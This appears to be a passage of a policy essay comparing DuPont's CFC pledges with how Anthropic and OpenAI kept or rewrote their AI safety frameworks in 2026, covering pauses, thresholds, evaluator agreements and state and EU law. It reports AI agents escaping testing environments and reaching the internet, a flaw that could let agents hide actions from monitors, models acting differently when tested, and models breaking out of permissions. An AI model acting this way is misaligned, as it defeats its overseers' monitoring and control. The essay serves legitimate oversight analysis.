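Government agencies and universities measured ozone in the open air with their own instruments, and anyone with the skill could check the records. AI models run on the developer's computers, and the developer does most of the testing for dangerous abilities. Outsiders can test a model after its release, but by then the company has already decided that it is safe to sell, and its strongest models may be unreleased.

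In 2026, METR, an independent research group that tests AI systems, came closest to providing an outside measurement. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate drew on unreleased Anthropic models.

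Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its research threshold. Anthropic took the same view in a filing to investors on 10 November, five days after METR's report, according to the Romanian site Playtech.ro in *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Outsiders can therefore judge whether a developer has crossed such a threshold, but METR could do so only because Anthropic gave it access, whereas the ozone scientists did not need DuPont's permission. METR's published report also leaves out some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

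A model can also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limits of its August report and says it may happen more often than the company believes. Measuring ozone did not change it, though the instruments had faults, such as the satellite's degraded calibration plate.

AI developers also differ from DuPont in what they could sell instead. DuPont could expect to sell new refrigerants after CFCs. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is the same model with safeguards. The developer can keep selling that and lose only the customers whose requests it now refuses, so a pledge to add safeguards is fairly cheap to keep. A pledge to halt is much more expensive because the developer may have nothing else to sell. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides access to their models. In the inequality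 used earlier for DuPont, the cost of stopping (C) is then very large and the gain from substitutes (S) is close to zero, so almost no loss of reputation would be large enough to make the company stop.

DuPont also dominated its market, so customers and competitors had to take notice when it announced a phase-out. No AI developer has that kind of dominance. According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's policy adds that if a careful developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

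DuPont used a version of this argument in the early 1990s, but it was weaker for CFCs, because any cut that its rivals did not offset would have spared some ozone. One careless developer might be enough to cause an AI catastrophe, so restraint by a single company may achieve less. But a careless company may also do far more damage than its market share suggests, and a developer that keeps its safeguards at least avoids being the cause.

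The timescales also differ. Thirteen years passed between DuPont's pledge and the senators' letter. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) that its models might plausibly reach the research threshold as soon as early 2027, and by November it was treating the threshold as met. If models improve at nearly twice the old rate, a six-month gap between Risk Reports covers almost as much progress as a year did before.

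Amodei's November essay addresses the problem of rivals by proposing legislation that would require outside testing and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). DuPont also came to support a rule for everyone, but only once it expected to profit from substitutes.

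## What AI developers did when their conditions came near

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI built models close to the thresholds in their safety frameworks, and each had to decide what its written promises required. Anthropic deleted its most demanding promise. OpenAI left the text of its framework unchanged and slowed some of its work, though in most cases an accident had already forced the decision.

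### Anthropic removes the promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The pause would have covered deployment as well as development, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". The Indian news site Firstpost reported that Anthropic had confirmed it would "no longer abide by" the commitment, and had blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its own, milder announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years, and was adding measures to make its decisions more transparent.

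Anthropic's old promise was to add safeguards when a model became more dangerous and to stop if the safeguards were not ready, which was harder to keep. It added safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of its third safety level because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. There is no public record of Anthropic pausing training under the commitment to stop before it dropped that commitment.

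The timing looks bad. Anthropic dropped the promise in the same month that it was struggling to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automated research, just as the promise might have started to constrain it. That doesn't prove that the difficulty caused the change. A company doesn't rewrite a policy of this length in a few weeks, and competition and weak regulation were real and long-standing. But a critic who held Anthropic to the 2023 text would have had a much stronger case in the summer of 2026 than in 2024, and by then Anthropic had replaced that text.

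Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old rule as a binary trigger and the new policy as a set of more flexible responses. A board member wrote that the company would do this rather than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the Greek myth, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the sirens without steering towards them. This is the same device as Schelling's burnt bridge, and the board member rejected it because nobody could foresee in 2023 what would be wise in 2026. That argument has some merit, but a conditional pledge is meant to bind a company that may no longer want to keep it when the time comes.

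Critics disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken a commitment or had never really made one. Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and asked why any other developer should make a commitment if Anthropic could not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote that he would "probably feel pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. In a discussion that followed Mowshowitz's post, a reader then asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance.

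The more useful argument took place in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post. One defender of the rewritten policy said he had always been clear that such policies would work mainly by turning into regulation. He now considered that extremely unlikely, so he thought Anthropic was right to aim for transparency instead. His critic replied that the old policy had never made clear when Anthropic would pause, because the decision ultimately depended on whether the leadership thought a pause was a good idea.

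Both have a point, but the defender was too pessimistic about regulation. As GovAI notes, company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws require developers to write and publish a framework, but they do not include the promise to pause.

### OpenAI disputes its own wording

OpenAI faced a smaller test in February, over the meaning of a few words. It had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had placed at its High level for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping misalignment safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work.

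OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and experts had found that the model lacked such autonomy. It also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report released with the model.

The wording of OpenAI's framework favours the Midas Project's position. The column that lists what OpenAI must do requires misalignment safeguards at the High level before any large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote that "it doesn’t look ambiguous to me".

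OpenAI could have given a better defence. Its framework accepts "lack of autonomous capability" as one of several ways to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, so OpenAI could have argued that the model met the requirement instead of arguing that the requirement did not apply. It would then have had to put its evidence in a safeguards report, and that evidence was weak. The company admitted that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

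As DuPont did in Heckert's letter of 4 March 1988, the AI developer said it stood by its pledge but interpreted it in a way that required no action that week.

### Astra crosses the Critical threshold

Six months later OpenAI reached the highest level in its framework, which required it to "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards. This requirement is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI specifies the safeguards itself.

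On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in its Astra model, and it announced this the next day. It paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls and continued the rest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. OpenAI moved its safety research to more secure systems first, and as of 18 August a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to move.

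On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also said in the post that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI deserves some credit for applying its own trigger against its commercial interest, before anyone outside could have forced it to, and for publishing evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws. DuPont did nothing comparable with the Academy's forecasts in the 1970s.

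It is harder to say whether OpenAI halted development, as its framework required. It stopped part of the work, and it could argue that it had specified its controls on 7 August and that whatever continued already met them. Nobody can check this against a standard written in advance, because the April 2025 framework describes safeguards to a High standard and leaves the Critical one for later. OpenAI had said in the framework that it expected to update the document again before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, and most of the text dated back to 2023. Two weeks later OpenAI applied the old definition of Critical to Astra. So the company reached its most dangerous level before its framework covered the safeguards for it, and wrote the substance of them in blog posts while the model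 was waiting for release.

The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient came from OpenAI too:

- On a set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, against 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, or by about four fifths.
- In tests that tempted a model to break into the surrounding systems when its task was too hard, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these without its cyber safeguards.
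- Monitoring programs check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it. In August OpenAI estimated that its internal monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

The first figure is for the model alone, so the remaining 8.5 per cent would still have to get past other filters. The second is encouraging, though a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

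OpenAI also released Astra to the public without its advanced cyber abilities, which only a small group of testers got at first. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that its safeguards might block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI justified the release by pointing to its safeguards and did not use the clause that lets it relax them when a rival releases something dangerous.

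All of this is the less demanding kind of compliance, in which a developer adds safeguards and carries on. It still delayed OpenAI, used computing power and annoyed customers. The strongest action named in the framework was to "halt", but in practice there was only a partial slowdown of a few weeks.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work several times between July and November. The immediate cause was usually that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had got out of the restricted environments where the companies were testing or training them.

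| Halt | What came just before | Did a written threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops its strongest models from running code or using internet tools in research systems (July) | A serious incident | No |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The same incident, and the first signs that Astra might be Critical | Partly |
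| Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and pauses its riskier training environments for several weeks (disclosed 31 August) | Incidents of its own | No |
| OpenAI stops training its most capable models for 11 days (20 September to 1 October) | A research model reaches the internet through a configuration error | No |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra (September onwards) | Its own safety tests | Possibly |

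OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the August pause: the July incident and the evidence about Astra. The incident probably mattered more, since OpenAI's later account ties the two-week pause to it and says the purpose was to harden the training systems. The framework gave OpenAI a reason to keep the strictest controls on Astra, but it is hard to separate the two reasons further from what the company has said.

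The framework did not cover what went wrong, because its triggers depend on a model's capabilities, and the incidents involved actions models were already taking inside OpenAI's own systems. Before July, the company had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses it considered riskiest and had not monitored some training and testing runs in which models had access to tools. A capability threshold can't detect a gap like that, and on 18 August OpenAI said it needed an approach that extended beyond the framework.

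OpenAI's September pause in training was the clearest stop of the year, and no written threshold had required it. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, by the company's account, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and restarted training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That leaves open whether a determined agent could find a more difficult route.

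OpenAI decided by itself to restart, and told the public on 23 October, three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, another independent safety group, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

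OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to being a finished product held back by a written standard. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirmed that the company was holding the model back to meet its safety standards. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misbehaviour by a model at the Critical level, and those safeguards are meant to prevent this sort of failure. But OpenAI had raised its standards since July and now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, so it's unclear whether the framework's 2025 text alone would have stopped the release.

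Anthropic's pause had even less to do with a written condition. Its 2026 policy promises a delay in only two situations, both depending on what competitors are doing. When it explained the pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, its post of 31 August, Anthropic gave neither as the reason. Twelve days earlier, Axios had contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Anthropic's position that its commitment to safe scaling hadn't changed and its guardrails prevented such misbehaviour.

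Outside pressure was heavy but mostly came after OpenAI had acted. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026), in a letter from several states, told OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its isolated testing environment was isolated. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, California's attorney general announced an investigation, members of Congress demanded records "to little avail", and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for a slowdown. OpenAI says, though, that it had restricted its research systems immediately after the incident, before the states wrote. The pressure may have made the pauses longer or the company more forthcoming about them, but it seems unlikely to have caused them.

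The pauses also bear on the argument Anthropic made in February. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators, according to Semafor. OpenAI then stopped some of its most important training twice in three months, without a legal requirement or an agreement from its rivals, though it complained of "great cost and delays". Both stops were short, and OpenAI had a repair to make and a date in sight, so they are weak evidence of whether a company could hold out for a year while competitors caught up. They do count against the stronger claim that pausing alone is pointless or impossible.

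### The promise to let evaluators in

OpenAI also made a pledge in September that outsiders could check within weeks. On 12 September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, matched an offer by Anthropic to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

The agreements are substantial. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't have a finding cut for being unflattering. Apollo may explain how the cuts limit its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

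Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but judged that the deal falls short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI says that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, whereas employee-level access would mean all of them. When OpenAI announced the agreements, it did not mention Altman's pledge and presented them as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord. Mowshowitz hopes that the pilot will lead to fuller access, and it might, since OpenAI calls this the first phase.

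### Scoring developers on their promises

These cases involve two companies that attract a lot of attention. The broadest study of whether AI developers keep voluntary commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They wrote a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration beginning in July 2023, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. They then used it to score 16 companies on their public disclosures.

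OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero doesn't show that a company left its models unprotected, because the study scores disclosure and firms have good reasons not to describe their security in public. Like the study of corporate climate targets, it also has no comparison group, so it can't show how much difference the commitments made. It does show that, for most signatories, an outsider could not have confirmed that they kept the promise on security, which is enough to let a company break it with almost no consequences.

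OpenAI's first place should also be read with care, because the study covers promises to test, report and share information. A company can do well on these without facing the harder question of whether it would stop. A high score from 2025 would not have predicted the arguments over GPT-5.3-Codex or Astra.

### What the law enforces

Several laws now give published frameworks some legal force. They differ on whether a company can be punished for violating its own framework and whether it can avoid punishment by rewriting it.

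| Source of force | Is breaking your own framework punishable? | Can the company rewrite it? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes, up to $1 million a violation | Yes, if it publishes the new text and its reasons |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, on a model close to California's | Probably, on similar terms |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Indirectly, through fines for breaching the Act | Yes, but EU regulators see each new version |
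| Deceptive-practice law | Only if the statement misled people | Yes, but earlier statements still count |
| OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware | They cover how directors decide, not the framework | Probably not without the attorneys general |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | Yes |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is the most direct. Nolan reported that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said it sets a low minimum standard because each company chooses the plan it has to follow. The law bans misleading statements about compliance. According to the law firm O'Melveny, developers must report safety incidents to the state's emergency services office and regularly send it their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally.

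The law has not yet had a real test. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the July incident fell entirely outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. The public learned of OpenAI's part in the incident from the company. OpenAI later asked the state to strengthen the law, whose first version it had opposed.

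A fine of $1 million is tiny compared with the cost of delaying a leading model. The law's bigger limitation is that it enforces OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. That document's top tier for cyberattacks uses almost the same definition as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, but leaves out the instruction to halt development. OpenAI does promise there not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but it says much less about training.

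So if OpenAI breached its halt clause in August, it probably didn't breach the text that California can enforce. It might still be liable if it made a misleading statement about its actions. The legal document is stricter in some ways, though. Its threshold for a catastrophic event is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, while the Preparedness Framework's is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The legal document also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from its voluntary framework in 2025. The company must publish any significant change to the legal document, with reasons, within 30 days.

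Anthropic's February rewrite shows how easily a company can amend its framework. California's law had been in force for less than two months, and it did not stop Anthropic from deleting its promise to pause, because the company published the new version and explained the change. A legal duty to follow a framework gives a company a reason to put less in it, but it also means the company is no longer free to ignore what remains.

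New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to bring it close to California's law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a developer can show that it complies by following a code of practice. Under the code, it writes a safety framework, follows it, and gives each revision to the EU's AI Office. A developer can still change its framework, but the AI Office will read the new version and can object. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, that is far more than California can impose, but the fine would be for breaking the Act, not the company's own promise.

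States also enforce laws against deceptive business practices. On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in state court, alleging deceptive practices, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). A state can bring such a case even if the company has no framework, and it can still rely on the company's earlier statements after a framework is revised. But the state has to show that the statement misled somebody, which is difficult if the company announced that it could amend its pledge.

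DuPont never put its pledge into a signed agreement with a regulator, but OpenAI has done something like that with part of its own. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh its stated mission as well as profit. In return they secured 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised the restructuring. The concession the campaign considers most important requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, making sure that advanced AI benefits everyone, when they decide on safety and security. In principle that rules out releasing a model because a competitor has done so. But the directors decide what the mission requires, so a state would have to prove what they were thinking to show a breach.

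The White House Accord has none of these supports. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce the agreement. Its first visible result is the four evaluators now working at OpenAI. On 12 September, Altman had promised them more access than they received in November. The Accord gave OpenAI a less demanding promise that it could say it had kept.
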